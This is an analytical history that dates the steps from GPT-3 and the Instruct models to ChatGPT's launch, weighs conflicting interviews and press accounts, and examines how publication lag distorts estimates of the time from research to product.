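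The first detailed account, Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023), appeared 56 days after the launch and drew on Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for the project's history. Roose's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) followed nine days later in the New York Times and relied on current and former employees who asked not to be named. OpenAI declined to comment and made nobody available for interview. Forbes also published remarks by Brockman that February, and Willison quotes some of them.

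Heaven's article came out in MIT Technology Review on 3 March 2023, 93 days after the launch. It is the earliest article in which several of ChatGPT's builders speak at length under their own names: Schulman, Leike, Fedus and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy. They were describing events less than a year old.

The later accounts add detail but rely on older memories. In December 2023, Weise and colleagues drew on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers across the technology industry. Schulman spoke to Patel in May 2024, about 18 months after the launch. The Verge interviewed Fedus, the researcher Christina Kim, the head of product Nick Turley and the engineering lead Sulman Choudhry for a December 2024 report. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* followed in 2025. In spring 2026, former directors of OpenAI testified about the launch in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

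| Step | Best date | Who describes it | Document from the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes WebGPT | December 2021 | The Verge | WebGPT paper |
| GPT-3.5 base model finishes training | Early 2022, probably before 15 March | Schulman, to Patel | Launch post |
| Work on a chat assistant begins | Early 2022 | Kahn; Schulman, to Patel | None known |
| Friends and family test it | Probably from summer 2022 | Heaven; The Verge | None known |
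| OpenAI sets the chatbot aside | Between August and November 2022 | Kahn; Forbes, in Willison | None known |
| Decision to launch | About 16–17 November 2022 | Roose; Business Insider; The Verge | None known |
| Public release | 30 November 2022 | All of them | Launch post and Altman's tweet |

### From WebGPT to a chat assistant

WebGPT was an OpenAI system that could search the internet and write answers to questions. The Verge says that ChatGPT was "effectively born" with it in December 2021. But that is when OpenAI published its paper on WebGPT, so the research must have started earlier.

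Schulman, who had worked on WebGPT, told Patel that question answering "really wants to be in a chat" because people want to ask follow-up questions, and the model should be able to ask what the user means if a question is ambiguous. He said it was clear after the first version that the next one should be conversational.

The Verge gives a slightly different account, in which the team took inspiration from WebGPT's conversational interface. Schulman describes WebGPT as mainly a question-answering system that still needed conversation. He is probably right, because he worked on both projects and could explain why one led to the other. The Verge may have merged WebGPT and the later move to conversation into one step.

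According to Kahn, another reason for the project was that a team wanted to improve GPT-3 with reinforcement learning and saw a chatbot as a good candidate, because dialogue would supply constant feedback. Kahn writes that in early 2022 the team started building what became ChatGPT.

These explanations could both be true, and they agree on the date. Schulman said the team built its assistant on GPT-3.5 and worked on it for most of 2022. He may have read Kahn's article before speaking to Patel, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. But Kahn reported the date only about a year after the events, and it fits the training date in the launch post, so early 2022 is a fairly safe estimate. Nobody describes a specific day when OpenAI decided to build a general chat model, and there may not have been one.

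Other companies already had chatbots. Schulman mentioned Google's Meena and LaMDA, which he thought were meant more for fun, such as playing a character, than for practical jobs like rewriting code. His team soon noticed that its own assistant was good at helping with code. The assistant could also browse the web at first, but the team later gave browsing less attention because the model could already answer so much without it.

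Schulman also explained why conversations made better training data than the earlier instruction format. Labelers for the Instruct models had to judge what it meant to complete a text helpfully, which he called a poorly defined task. With chat, people already had an idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so their examples were more consistent and the model developed a more coherent personality. Fedus had told Heaven a year earlier that the conversational data had a big positive effect. OpenAI has published no experiment that isolates this effect, so the claim rests on the team's judgement.

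### Private testing and a detour

Schulman told Heaven that OpenAI had tested earlier versions "for a few months" before the launch. He told Patel that friends and family had the assistant "for a while". According to The Verge, there were about 50 of these testers, and Turley emailed each of them daily. Leike also mentioned an early-access programme for trusted users, who may have been the same people.

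None of these accounts gives a starting month. A few months before mid-November would be the summer of 2022, which fits Kahn's order of events, in which the testing came before a change of plan in the autumn. The Verge reports that OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference that year, to almost no reaction. Build took place in late May, so OpenAI had a chatbot to show by then, though The Verge doesn't say how closely it resembled ChatGPT.

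The testers were outside the development team, so ChatGPT, like GPT-3, was first used some time before its announcement. For both, the announcement date is the earliest documented day of use.

The accounts seem to disagree about what the testers thought. In March 2023, Schulman said that they had positive impressions, but Brockman had told Kahn in January that they didn't take to the chatbot as OpenAI had hoped, because they weren't sure what they were supposed to talk about. Both could be right if a few testers were enthusiastic and many rarely came back, which fits the figures in The Verge. Fedus recalled that about 10% of the group used the chatbot every day, which would be about five people, and Kim remembered two who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Fedus couldn't remember the exact figures, though, and The Verge notes that the team only later came to see this pattern as a sign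 of lasting appeal.

OpenAI then turned its attention from chat to GPT-4, which Schulman says finished training in August 2022. The company's main reinforcement learning project at the time was instruction following, so it tuned GPT-4 as an instruction model first. By his account, the results were unreliable but sometimes amazing, and "people forgot about chat for a little while".

Brockman instead described a change of strategy. He told Kahn that OpenAI had tried to build expert chatbots for professionals in particular fields, but lacked the right training data. According to the Forbes passage in Willison, Altman and others decided in the autumn to shelve the general chatbot in favour of such specialised products, then reversed the decision in November after the alternatives failed to catch on inside the company. The Verge describes the episode as a debate about whether to narrow the chatbot's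 focus to meetings, writing or coding, with Schulman arguing for keeping it broad.

The version in which OpenAI shelved the chatbot is more convincing. Two outlets reported it within three months of the launch, partly from on-the-record comments by Brockman, and Roose's anonymous sources also described executives deciding to "dust off" an unreleased chatbot. Having shelved a product that became a hit is also mildly embarrassing for a company president to admit. Schulman's explanation doesn't contradict this version, since different teams could have lost interest for different reasons. Together the accounts place the lull between August and mid-November, though work on the chatbot may not have stopped completely.

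Schulman said that the team later combined the instruction and chat data to get the strengths of both. OpenAI confirmed in the launch post that it had combined them, but not when. Schulman also recalled another instruction-following model, trained with reinforcement learning and released a little before ChatGPT. His description matches text-davinci-003. He thought that this model with a chat interface would have been fairly close to ChatGPT, though less accurate about facts and its own limits.

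### The decision to launch

Roose gives the most precise date for the decision. In mid-November, an executive told staff to release a chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5" in two weeks, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. That puts the instruction to staff on Thursday 17 November. According to The Verge, the final decision came with two weeks left in the month, or about 16 November. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Altman approved the launch about two weeks beforehand.

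A decision on 16 or 17 November fits all three reports. The reports are not all independent, because two go back to the same newspaper and The Verge also refers to that newspaper's reporting. But Roose's sources spoke within about eleven weeks of the event, and The Verge did its own interviews with people on the team, so the date is unlikely to be wrong by more than a few days.

The timing of Galactica, a science-writing model that Meta put online on 15 November and withdrew within three days, offers a small check on this date. The Verge lists Galactica's failure among the team's worries as it debated the launch. If that is right, the debate was still going on around the time of the decision, or some employees kept arguing after it.

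The accounts differ more about who decided. Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote and that he and Altman pushed for an early release. Roose's sources credited OpenAI's top executives, and Business Insider names Altman. These could all describe the same decision if Schulman won the argument and Altman gave formal approval. Fedus and Kim had little to gain from flattering Schulman, who had left for Anthropic, a rival, by the time of the interview. But they had worked with him and would have seen more of his part in the argument than of any discussion among executives. In his interview with Patel, Schulman claimed no such role, saying only that "we were thinking about doing a public release".

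The team gave up its Thanksgiving plans and spent the remaining two weeks preparing. Kim told The Verge that most of the system already existed but nobody had tested its security, so the team concentrated on red-teaming, or trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The two weeks therefore cover the final preparations for release, not the time it took to build ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed the name in this period. Roose's sources remembered the announcement under the old name, and Turley described the switch to "ChatGPT" as a split-second decision.

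OpenAI may also have built the interface before it decided to launch ChatGPT. Business Insider reports that the company reused one it had made earlier in 2022 for a demonstration to Bill Gates, which would explain how it could turn a model into a public website so quickly.

### Was it a response to a rival?

GPT-4 was nearly ready, and OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. According to Roose, some executives worried that competitors would release chatbots first. They also thought that quickly releasing an older model would bring in feedback to improve the new one.

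In *Empire of AI*, Hao writes more specifically that rumours of a rival chatbot from Anthropic prompted the launch. This is compatible with The Verge's account that Schulman made the final call, although the two are sometimes contrasted. The rumours could have led OpenAI to discuss a launch, and Schulman could then have made the decision.

It is harder to tell how much the rumours mattered. Roose reported the fear of competitors only 65 days after the launch, so people probably didn't invent it in hindsight. However, he didn't name the competitor. By 2025 Anthropic had become one of OpenAI's main rivals, and people who remembered a general worry about competition could easily have attached it to Anthropic. Or Hao may have found better sources. Both writers could also have spoken to some of the same people.

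OpenAI's employees had an incentive to give other reasons. The launch post says only that the company wanted to collect feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses, and The Verge reports that Schulman and Altman believed in putting AI into people's hands early. According to Forbes, the success of tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion also played a part. Kahn raised the possibility that OpenAI had timed the launch to help with fundraising, which the company denied. Feedback is the only one of these motives that a document from the launch confirms, but a company is unlikely to announce in a blog post that it is worried about a competitor.

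Most likely, competition affected the timing and the desire for feedback made an early release easier to justify. Neither motive changes the date of the decision by more than a few days.

### How surprised OpenAI was

Nearly everyone involved remembers expecting little. Weise and colleagues report that Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes" the evening before the launch. The wording used at launch supports these memories. OpenAI called ChatGPT a free research preview, and Altman described it in the announcement thread as an early demo with many limitations. Fedus told Heaven that the team had not wanted to oversell it, so the modest tone was partly deliberate.

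The details of these stories are less reliable. Willison (2023) quotes a November 2023 report that staff bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. A year later, The Verge reported that staff guessed in a Slack poll, mostly between 10,000 and 50,000, and that somebody suggested a million. These may have been separate events. But the earlier version is slightly more believable, because ChatGPT did reach a million users in five days, and a correct guess could have been added later to improve the story.

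Accounts of how many people used ChatGPT also differ. Roose's sources said it had more than 30 million users after two months, while Weise and colleagues wrote that it passed 100 million within a few weeks. The journalists may have been counting different things, but the gap is a reason not to treat a round number from a retrospective article as a measurement.

Leike was very likely exaggerating when he told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI" sat down and tried to break the model in the final tests. The report that Willison quotes says that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice that the launch had happened, though they could have tested the model without knowing when it would come out. Turley also remembered releasing ChatGPT right before a winter holiday, but the launch came six days after Thanksgiving and more than three weeks before Christmas.

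Such errors matter much less for the order of events. Most of the builders agree that the chat project grew from earlier question-answering and instruction work, went through private testing, lost priority and then returned suddenly in November. That order is a reasonably safe basis for dating a step to a season, but an exact date needs a source closer to the event.

### What the board knew

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified at the 2026 trial on 6 May that the board had learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Altman and Brockman were also directors, so she must have meant the other members. If Toner is right, those members took no part in the mid-November decision and learned of the launch on 30 November at the earliest.

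Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. The article says the board raised this concern while OpenAI was preparing the release. That timing is hard to reconcile with Toner's testimony, because directors who first heard of ChatGPT on social media couldn't have objected to it beforehand. Zilis's quoted words could equally describe a complaint made after the launch, which would be consistent with Toner's account.

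Both testified under oath, which discourages lying but doesn't make memories more than three years old more accurate. They also had connections to the dispute. Toner was on the board that removed Altman in November 2023, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But learning of a major product from social media is unusual, so a person is more likely to remember it than an exact date or number. The report that some employees missed the launch also makes it more plausible that directors did.

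The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict concerned those claims, so it doesn't settle whether Toner and Zilis remembered the launch correctly.

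## How long each step took

OpenAI took seven or eight months to go from the GPT-3 preprint to offering customers an instruction-following model, and about 22 more months to release ChatGPT. To make the steps comparable, the table dates each milestone by the earliest documented date on which people outside its team could read about it or use it.

| Milestone | Earliest date outside the team | Precision | What outsiders could do | Days after GPT-3 |
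|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | Exact | Read the paper | 0 |
| First Instruct model | January 2021 | Month | Use it through the API | 218–248 |
| Natural Instructions | 18 April 2021 | Exact | Read the paper | 325 |
| FLAN | 3 September 2021 | Exact | Read the paper | 463 |
| T0 | 15 October 2021 | Exact | Read the paper | 505 |
| Instruct models become the default | 27 January 2022 | Exact | Use them through the API | 609 |
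| First Instruct model built on GPT-3.5 | About 15 March 2022 | Inferred | Use it through the API | About 656 |
| First documented RLHF model on the API | Late November 2022 | Inferred | Use it through the API | Shortly before 916 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Exact | Use it on a website | 916 |

The preprint dates are exact as submission dates, though readers may have had to wait a few days for the papers to appear.

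The rule counts both reading about a milestone and using it, because some milestones are papers and others are products. This favours FLAN over the first Instruct model. Google didn't release the 137-billion-parameter FLAN, so it would have no date if the rule counted only use.

January 2021 is the least precise of the main dates, but it can be checked against two statements from OpenAI. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI listed the Instruct Series among improvements to the API "over the past year". In January 2022, it said the models had been in beta for "more than a year". Taken literally, these statements put the first deployment between 18 November 2020 and 27 January 2021, which is consistent with the January date. Even the earliest date in that range would shorten the first step only to 174 days, a little under six months.

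### The intervals

The intervals are simplest to check by numbering the days of each year. GPT-3's preprint appeared on day 149 of 2020, a leap year, with 217 days left in the year. FLAN came on day 246 of 2021 and T0 on day 288. In 2022, the Instruct models became the default on day 27 and ChatGPT came out on day 334.

| Step | Working | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to first Instruct model | 217 + 1, or 217 + 31 | 218–248 |
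| GPT-3 to FLAN | 217 + 246 | 463 |
| First Instruct model to FLAN | 246 − 31, or 246 − 1 | 215–245 |
| FLAN to T0 | 288 − 246 | 42 |
| T0 to Instruct models as default | (365 − 288) + 27 | 104 |
| First Instruct model to default | (365 − 31) + 27, or (365 − 1) + 27 | 361–391 |
| Default to ChatGPT | 334 − 27 | 307 |
| GPT-3 to ChatGPT | 217 + 365 + 334 | 916 |

The exact day in January is uncertain, so up to 30 days could belong to either the first step or the year of beta testing, but the total doesn't change.

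The 916 days can be divided by publication or by what OpenAI's customers could use. By publication, 463 days passed between GPT-3 and FLAN, then 42 to T0, 104 to OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT and 307 to ChatGPT. This looks like a 15-month pause followed by three announcements in less than five months. For customers, the first instruction-following model arrived 218 to 248 days after GPT-3, such models became the default 361 to 391 days later, and ChatGPT followed after another 307. On this count, OpenAI produced a usable version quickly and spent much longer turning it into a product for everyone.

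### Two parallel lines of work

Two parallel lines of work followed GPT-3, one at OpenAI and one at Google and in academic groups. People often tell this history in order of publication, from GPT-3 through FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT to ChatGPT, which makes each step look like a response to the one before. But OpenAI's customers had an Instruct model seven to eight months before the FLAN preprint, so FLAN can't have led to that model.

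The researchers' accounts of what they drew on mostly support this. Ouyang and colleagues say their method follows OpenAI's earlier studies of human feedback, on writing style and summarization. They discuss Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0 separately, as related research, and use the FLAN and T0 data only for comparison. OpenAI likewise credited its own earlier work in its January 2022 announcement, describing InstructGPT as the first time it had applied its several years of alignment research to a product.

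The first version of the FLAN paper cites different earlier work. Wei and colleagues compare their instructions to those in a 2018 study by McCann and others, which turned ten language tasks into questions about a text. They also discuss the Turking Test, meta-tuning, Natural Instructions and CrossFit, so they knew of all four by September 2021. They don't mention human feedback in their discussion of related work.

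The two lines of work also used different training data. Wei and colleagues rewrote public datasets because creating many tasks from scratch would have taken too many resources. OpenAI paid people to write tasks and answers, then collected requests from its customers.

However, the two lines weren't completely separate. The first FLAN paper mentions OpenAI's Instruct Series, then a beta product, so Wei and colleagues knew about it before releasing their preprint. They note that OpenAI had not published a paper about it, but that its goals appeared similar to their own, judging by examples on the company's website.

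The Instruct Series could have encouraged Google's researchers to pursue the same goal, especially as nobody has published a date for Maarten Bosma's original idea, but it could hardly have given them the method. When Webson and Pavlick wrote *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, the only official explanation they could find was a sentence on OpenAI's website, which described the models as sharing GPT-3's abilities but being better at understanding and following instructions. Webson was one of T0's lead researchers and Pavlick advised the FLAN team, so people close to both projects knew that the models existed but not how OpenAI had trained them.

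FLAN came too late to affect the first Instruct model, but it could have influenced OpenAI's later models. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 on FLAN's data and suggested that the most broadly capable instruction-following model would combine academic tasks with customers' requests. OpenAI may have combined them for ChatGPT, but it has not published the model's full training data. Liam Fedus, whom Wei and colleagues thank in the FLAN paper for help with debugging, later worked on ChatGPT.

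Still, all the ingredients OpenAI has named for ChatGPT came from its own work: a GPT-3.5 model, the InstructGPT data and conversations written by its trainers. OpenAI would very probably have built ChatGPT without FLAN or T0, although their results may have given it more confidence in the approach.

### Where the time went

Any division of the 916 days by type of work is approximate, because the types overlap. For example, when customers tested the early Instruct models, they also supplied the prompts that OpenAI used to train the next ones.

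| Part of the work | Best estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for tuning | Hours to weeks for each final run | High |
| Labelers' work for InstructGPT | About three months, if full-time | Low |
| Beta testing of the Instruct models | 361–391 days | High |
| Setting the chatbot aside | At most about 108 days | Medium |
| Research | Mixed in with everything else | Low |

Instruction tuning took little **computation** compared with GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues report that the original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13% as much, and training the largest RLHF model took 60, or 1.6%.

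By these figures, a cluster that could train GPT-3 in 14.8 days would finish the demonstration training in about half an hour and the RLHF training in about six hours. A cluster a hundredth of that size would take about 2 days and 24 days. The real RLHF run may have been slower, because the model has to write answers as it trains, which often uses chips less efficiently. There must also have been many trial runs. Even so, computing time is unlikely to explain most of a step that lasted seven months or more.

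This applies only to tuning. OpenAI also trained a new base model for ChatGPT and hasn't said how long that took. But the GPT-3.5 model had finished training by early 2022, so its training can't account for most of the 307 days between the Instruct models becoming the default and ChatGPT's release.

**Data collection** took longer, though OpenAI hasn't published its labelers' hours. Ouyang and colleagues say their team of about 40 contractors worked full-time. If each of the roughly 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 rankings took half an hour, which is only a guess, the total would be 23,000 hours, or a little over 14 weeks for 40 people working 40 hours a week.

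The first Instruct model needed much less time because OpenAI trained it on only some of the demonstrations. At the same rate, the team could have written all 13,000 in about four weeks, though hiring and training the labelers would have added to that time. OpenAI also dropped an early question that asked labelers whether each answer was potentially harmful, because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

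Labelers' hours also leave out the time spent waiting for the reinforcement learning prompts, which customers could start writing only after the first deployment. Training and ranking could alternate. Most ranked answers came from models trained on demonstrations, but some came from RLHF models, which had needed an earlier round of rankings.

**Beta testing** was the longest measurable step. The Instruct models were in beta for 361 to 391 days before they became the default, which is 39% to 43% of the time from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. The length is fairly certain, but it's less clear why the beta took that long. During that year OpenAI was also collecting prompts, developing RLHF and releasing new versions to its testers.

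The research went on for most of the year, since OpenAI very probably ran its comparison with T0 at least 257 days after the first deployment. But the models that became the default used a simpler method than the paper's RLHF models, so they could have been ready well before the research ended.

**Decisions to wait** are the hardest part to measure, because companies rarely record the day a product could have come out but didn't. OpenAI did have a policy of expanding access slowly. When it launched the API, it said it could limit access to approved customers and broaden it over time, which it considered safer than releasing a model it couldn't take back. It ended the waitlist 525 days after announcing the API, and said progress on its safeguards had made this possible.

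For most of the Instruct models' beta, this policy limited who could try them. Ouyang and colleagues say the waitlist began with OpenAI employees, which biased the early users towards the company's own networks. But the waitlist applied to the whole API, and the Instruct models stayed optional for 70 days after it ended. Safety policy may therefore explain why the beta started small, but not why it lasted as long as it did.

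The clearest delay came in 2022, when OpenAI set its chatbot aside. According to participants, the delay fell between August and mid-November, when OpenAI decided to launch the chatbot. If OpenAI lost interest on 1 August and regained it on 17 November, the delay was 108 days, or about a third of the time between the Instruct models becoming the default and ChatGPT's release. It was probably shorter, since some accounts date the change of plan to the autumn and some work may have continued. The final preparations took about two weeks.

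The time spent on research can't be separated from the time spent on the other steps. Google's work on FLAN probably lasted two to eight months before the preprint, and much of that went into converting datasets and writing templates. At OpenAI, researchers were still improving the method while customers used its early versions. It is therefore fairly safe to say that work with people, including labelers, testers and customers, took longer than the computation. It is much less certain how much sooner OpenAI could have launched ChatGPT if it had hurried.

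### How earlier timelines differ

*The Flan Collection* (Longpre et al., 2023) includes a timeline of public instruction-tuning collections. The timeline gives only months, which match the preprint dates: April 2021 for Natural Instructions and CrossFit, September for FLAN, and October for T0. It also dates Google's Flan-T5 to October 2022, which supports the usual date for that model.

The timeline omits OpenAI's Instruct models because it covers only public collections. Longpre and colleagues left out human feedback partly because so little of the data was public, and described it as one of two new directions in "concurrent and future work". The omission is reasonable in a history of open datasets, but it could mislead readers about when products began to use people's demonstrations. The first Instruct model would come second on the timeline, before Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0.

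The first entry is UnifiedQA, which put many tasks into a single question-answering format. It came out in May 2020, the same month as the GPT-3 preprint. Longpre and colleagues don't name it among the collections built specifically to help models follow unseen instructions, so it is better to treat it as a forerunner. If it does count as instruction tuning, the idea dates to about 11 months before Natural Instructions.

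The timeline also uses the figure of 620,000 examples from the older draft of Natural Instructions, while *Instruction Tuning Vol. 1* gives the later figure of 193,000.

Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) had a different aim. They wanted to work out where ChatGPT's abilities came from, and they published their reconstruction of the GPT-3.5 models on 11 December 2022, three days after they started writing it. They kept editing it until May 2023. A copy from February 2023, *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), contains these dates:

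| Milestone | Date in the reconstruction | Best date from other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | July 2020 | 28 May 2020 |
| First Instruct model | Linked to a paper of March 2022 | January 2021 |
| text-davinci-002 | May–June 2022 | About 15 March 2022 |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | Late November 2022 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 30 November 2022 |

The July date for GPT-3 also appears in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*. It probably comes from the last arXiv version of the GPT-3 paper or from the July wave of beta access. Fu and colleagues describe the paper and the model as one release, but Tech Brew reported at the time that the paper came out in May and the wider beta in July.

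The difference for the first Instruct model is much larger. Fu and colleagues correctly matched it to the part of the InstructGPT paper about training on demonstrations, but the only date they gave was the paper's, March 2022. That date is 13 to 15 months late if read as the model's release date. It also puts instruction tuning after Codex, OpenAI's programming model, whose paper they date to July 2021. Customers had an Instruct model at least five months before July 2021. Fu and colleagues don't seem to have believed that instruction tuning began in 2022, since they say elsewhere that OpenAI worked on it during 2020 and 2021.

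Their reason for dating text-davinci-002 to May or June is less clear. That is at least three weeks too late, since OpenAI's announcement was already circulating on 8 April. They may have used the date when researchers began to discuss the model widely. They correctly identified its training method with the help of OpenAI's index, at a time when many researchers thought it was an RLHF model.

The reconstruction by Fu and colleagues also fits the idea of two parallel lines, since it lists FLAN and T0 as open approximations of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models rather than as steps towards them. But a reader who took its dates as first-release dates would put the first Instruct model 19 to 21 months after GPT-3 and only eight or nine months before ChatGPT.

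## How publication lag changes the estimates

OpenAI took about nine months to turn its instruction-following models into ChatGPT if we count from the InstructGPT preprint, but almost two years if we count from the month when customers first used such a model. The estimates differ because of publication lag, as the preprint came out more than a year after customers started using the models.

### The arithmetic

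Let I be the date of an idea, P the date of its publication and R the date when a product that uses it comes out. The true idea-to-product time is R − I. Outsiders usually know P but not I, so they measure R − P, which is too short by the publication lag, P − I:

R − I = (R − P) + (P − I)

If a team starts work in January, publishes in July and releases a product the following January, the work takes twelve months, but counting from the publication date gives six.

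The choice of product can cause an error in the opposite direction. People usually measure to the product they have heard of, but customers may already have been using the method in a less famous one. The result is then too long by the gap between the two releases. An interval from publication to a famous product contains both errors:

measured time = true time to first product − publication lag + gap between products

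InstructGPT's dates are unusually far apart, which makes both errors easy to see.

| Starting point | Date | Days to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS opens | 28 November 2022 | 2 |
| arXiv preprint | 4 March 2022 | 271 |
| OpenAI's announcement | 27 January 2022 | 307 |
| First use by customers | January 2021 | 668–698 |
| Start of product-oriented work | May or June 2020 | 883–943 |

The last date is the least reliable because it depends on what Long Ouyang recalled about two years later. The same paper also has two publication dates, and the estimate is two days if counted from the conference and nine months if counted from the preprint.

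If R is the release of the first Instruct model instead of ChatGPT, R − P is between −427 and −397 days, because the product came out 13 to 14 months before the paper. The dates are correct, and the formula still works. The publication lag, from the start of the work in May or June 2020 to the preprint, was 612 to 672 days. Adding it gives 185 to 275 days, so OpenAI took about six to nine months to go from starting the work to a usable product. Deleting negative intervals as typing errors would remove this valid case.

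The 271 days from the preprint to ChatGPT also fall within that range, but only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. The publication lag makes the measured time 20 to 22 months too short, and choosing ChatGPT instead of the first Instruct model makes it 22 to 23 months too long. Nine months is therefore a fair estimate of how long OpenAI took to get from the idea to a first product, but the same shortcut could be badly wrong for another method.

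The negative interval also depends on counting training on written demonstrations alone as the method. The first Instruct model was trained only that way, while most of the paper is about RLHF. The first documented product to use full RLHF came almost nine months after the preprint, so R − P is positive for that method.

### When the lag is large enough to matter

A given lag matters less over a longer interval. The table adds six months, or 183 days, to four intervals that end with ChatGPT. The longest starts in June 2017, when Google researchers posted their preprint on the transformer, the neural network design that GPT-3 and ChatGPT use.

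| Starting preprint | Measured days to ChatGPT | Increase from a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 271 | 68% |
| FLAN | 453 | 40% |
| GPT-3 | 916 | 20% |
| Transformer | 1,979–2,008 | 9% |

An error of six months could change the answer to whether a laboratory could repeat the step from InstructGPT to ChatGPT within a year, though it is small when the question is whether basic research takes five years or fifteen to reach the public.

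The six-month lag is only an illustration. FLAN's lag was probably two to eight months, but InstructGPT's was 20 to 22 months. A lag that long would lengthen even the transformer interval by about a third.

Publication lag changes the interval between two papers only by the difference between their lags. Google's FLAN preprint came 42 days before BigScience's T0 preprint. If both teams had needed six months to publish, they would also have started 42 days apart. But if BigScience had needed two months longer than Google, it would have started almost three weeks earlier. The order of two preprints this close together is therefore poor evidence of who had the idea first.

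### What studies of preprints measure

Most studies of publication delay measure the time from when a preprint appears to when a journal publishes the final version. They don't measure how long the work existed before the preprint, so they don't provide a typical lag that could be added to correct every interval.

*Is there any measurable benefit in publishing preprints* (2014) gives a mean delay of 263 days and a median of 231 for the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*. *A Systematic Literature Review of Machine Learning Techniques for Observational Constraints* (2025), which covers fewer than 30 cosmology papers, finds mean delays of about five to eight months, depending on the journal. Individual papers in that sample took one to fourteen months.

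From preprint to the opening of the conference, GPT-3 and T0 each took 192 days, FLAN 234, InstructGPT 269 and Natural Instructions 399. The median for these five papers, the ones covered in this history, is 234 days, almost the same as for the biology journal. This is a little surprising, since computer scientists often choose conferences because they are faster. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a timeline of language models based on conference dates will typically run seven or eight months late.

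These delays also change over time. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) tracks articles in *Physical Review D* from 1996 to 2012 and finds that the median delay fell. The journal may have become faster, or physicists may have started posting their preprints later. If they were posting later, preprints would be less reliable for dating ideas, because the delay would have moved to before the preprint, where nobody can measure it.

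*How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) covers a much larger sample of 141,961 computer science preprints posted to arXiv from 2008 to 2017. It measures how many reached a peer-reviewed venue, but not how long they took. About 66% were published under the same title and 11% under a different one, and the researchers found no published version of the rest, nearly a quarter. The 11% is approximate because the language model they used to match changed titles was right only 78% of the time in tests.

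A timeline built from conference and journal records would leave out a large share of the work. It would miss, for example, a 2012 preprint on ADADELTA, a method for training neural networks, which had more than 3,000 citations when Lin and colleagues checked. Changed titles, like that of the meta-tuning paper, can also make work look newer than it is.

Preprint dates can be misleading too. Most of the published papers went onto arXiv before publication, but some authors posted theirs afterwards, more often for conference papers than for journal articles. For example, the journal version of the study by Lin and colleagues came out in 2020 and the arXiv copy in August 2023, so the arXiv date is about three years too late. The safest rule is to use the earliest public date.

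### Seventeen years, measured several ways

Medical researchers have studied a longer part of the process that turns an idea into a product. Many of them repeat that research takes an average of 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that estimated such delays and found that few of the estimates were comparable.

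Three of the sources arrived at 17 years by timing different things. One added up earlier estimates of separate stages, from original research to use in practice. Another traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers. The third gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. *How long does biomedical research take?* notes that these estimates cover different but overlapping parts of the process.

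The other studies in the review show how much the endpoints matter:

| What the study timed | Years |
|---|---|
| Registration of an AIDS trial to its publication | Median 5.5 |
| Start of a drug's clinical testing to marketing approval | 7.5 |
| Publication of research to a UK clinical guideline | Median 8, range 0–49 |
| First description of a treatment to a highly cited paper on it | Median 24 |
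| Enabling research to a drug on the market | Mean 28, range 11–67 |

Several of these intervals could reasonably count as the time from research to practice, and the longest average is about five times the shortest. ChatGPT's history has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the time to release ranges from two days to 31 months depending on the starting date.

The medians of separate stages don't generally add up to the median of the total, partly because a few very slow trials can affect each stage differently. In the AIDS study, the median time was 2.6 years from registration to completion, 1.4 years from completion to first journal submission, and 0.8 years from submission to publication. Those add up to 4.8 years, but the median for the whole process was 5.5. Morris and colleagues criticise the first of the 17-year estimates for a related reason. One of its components was a range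 of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for this would change the total to 17 to 23 years.

The AIDS trials also give the closest measure of the relevant lag, the time between finishing work and publishing it. It was roughly two years, based on the medians for the last two stages. That is far too long to apply to machine learning, where researchers can post a preprint as soon as they finish writing. But the trials show that delays before submission can be longer than peer review, which people usually blame.

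An error in the lag can distort estimates that depend on it. A study of British heart disease research estimated that the health benefits returned 9% a year, assuming the research took 17 years to help patients. With a lag of 10 years the return rose to 13%, and with 25 years it fell to 6%. Forecasts of AI products have the same weakness if forecasters use one average delay without checking which events mark its start and end.

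Medicine also has negative intervals. Morris and colleagues point out that doctors sometimes use a treatment before any guideline recommends it, so using the guideline's date to measure the delay overestimates it. Early use doesn't prove that a treatment works, however. For 25 years, doctors gave lidocaine to prevent complications after heart attacks without evidence that it was effective. OpenAI's customers likewise had the first Instruct model before anyone outside the company could check how it worked or how good it was.

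### Choosing the idea after seeing the winner

Even with perfect dates, someone has to decide which work counts as the idea. Knowing that ChatGPT succeeded makes it easy to pick out the earlier papers that resemble it.

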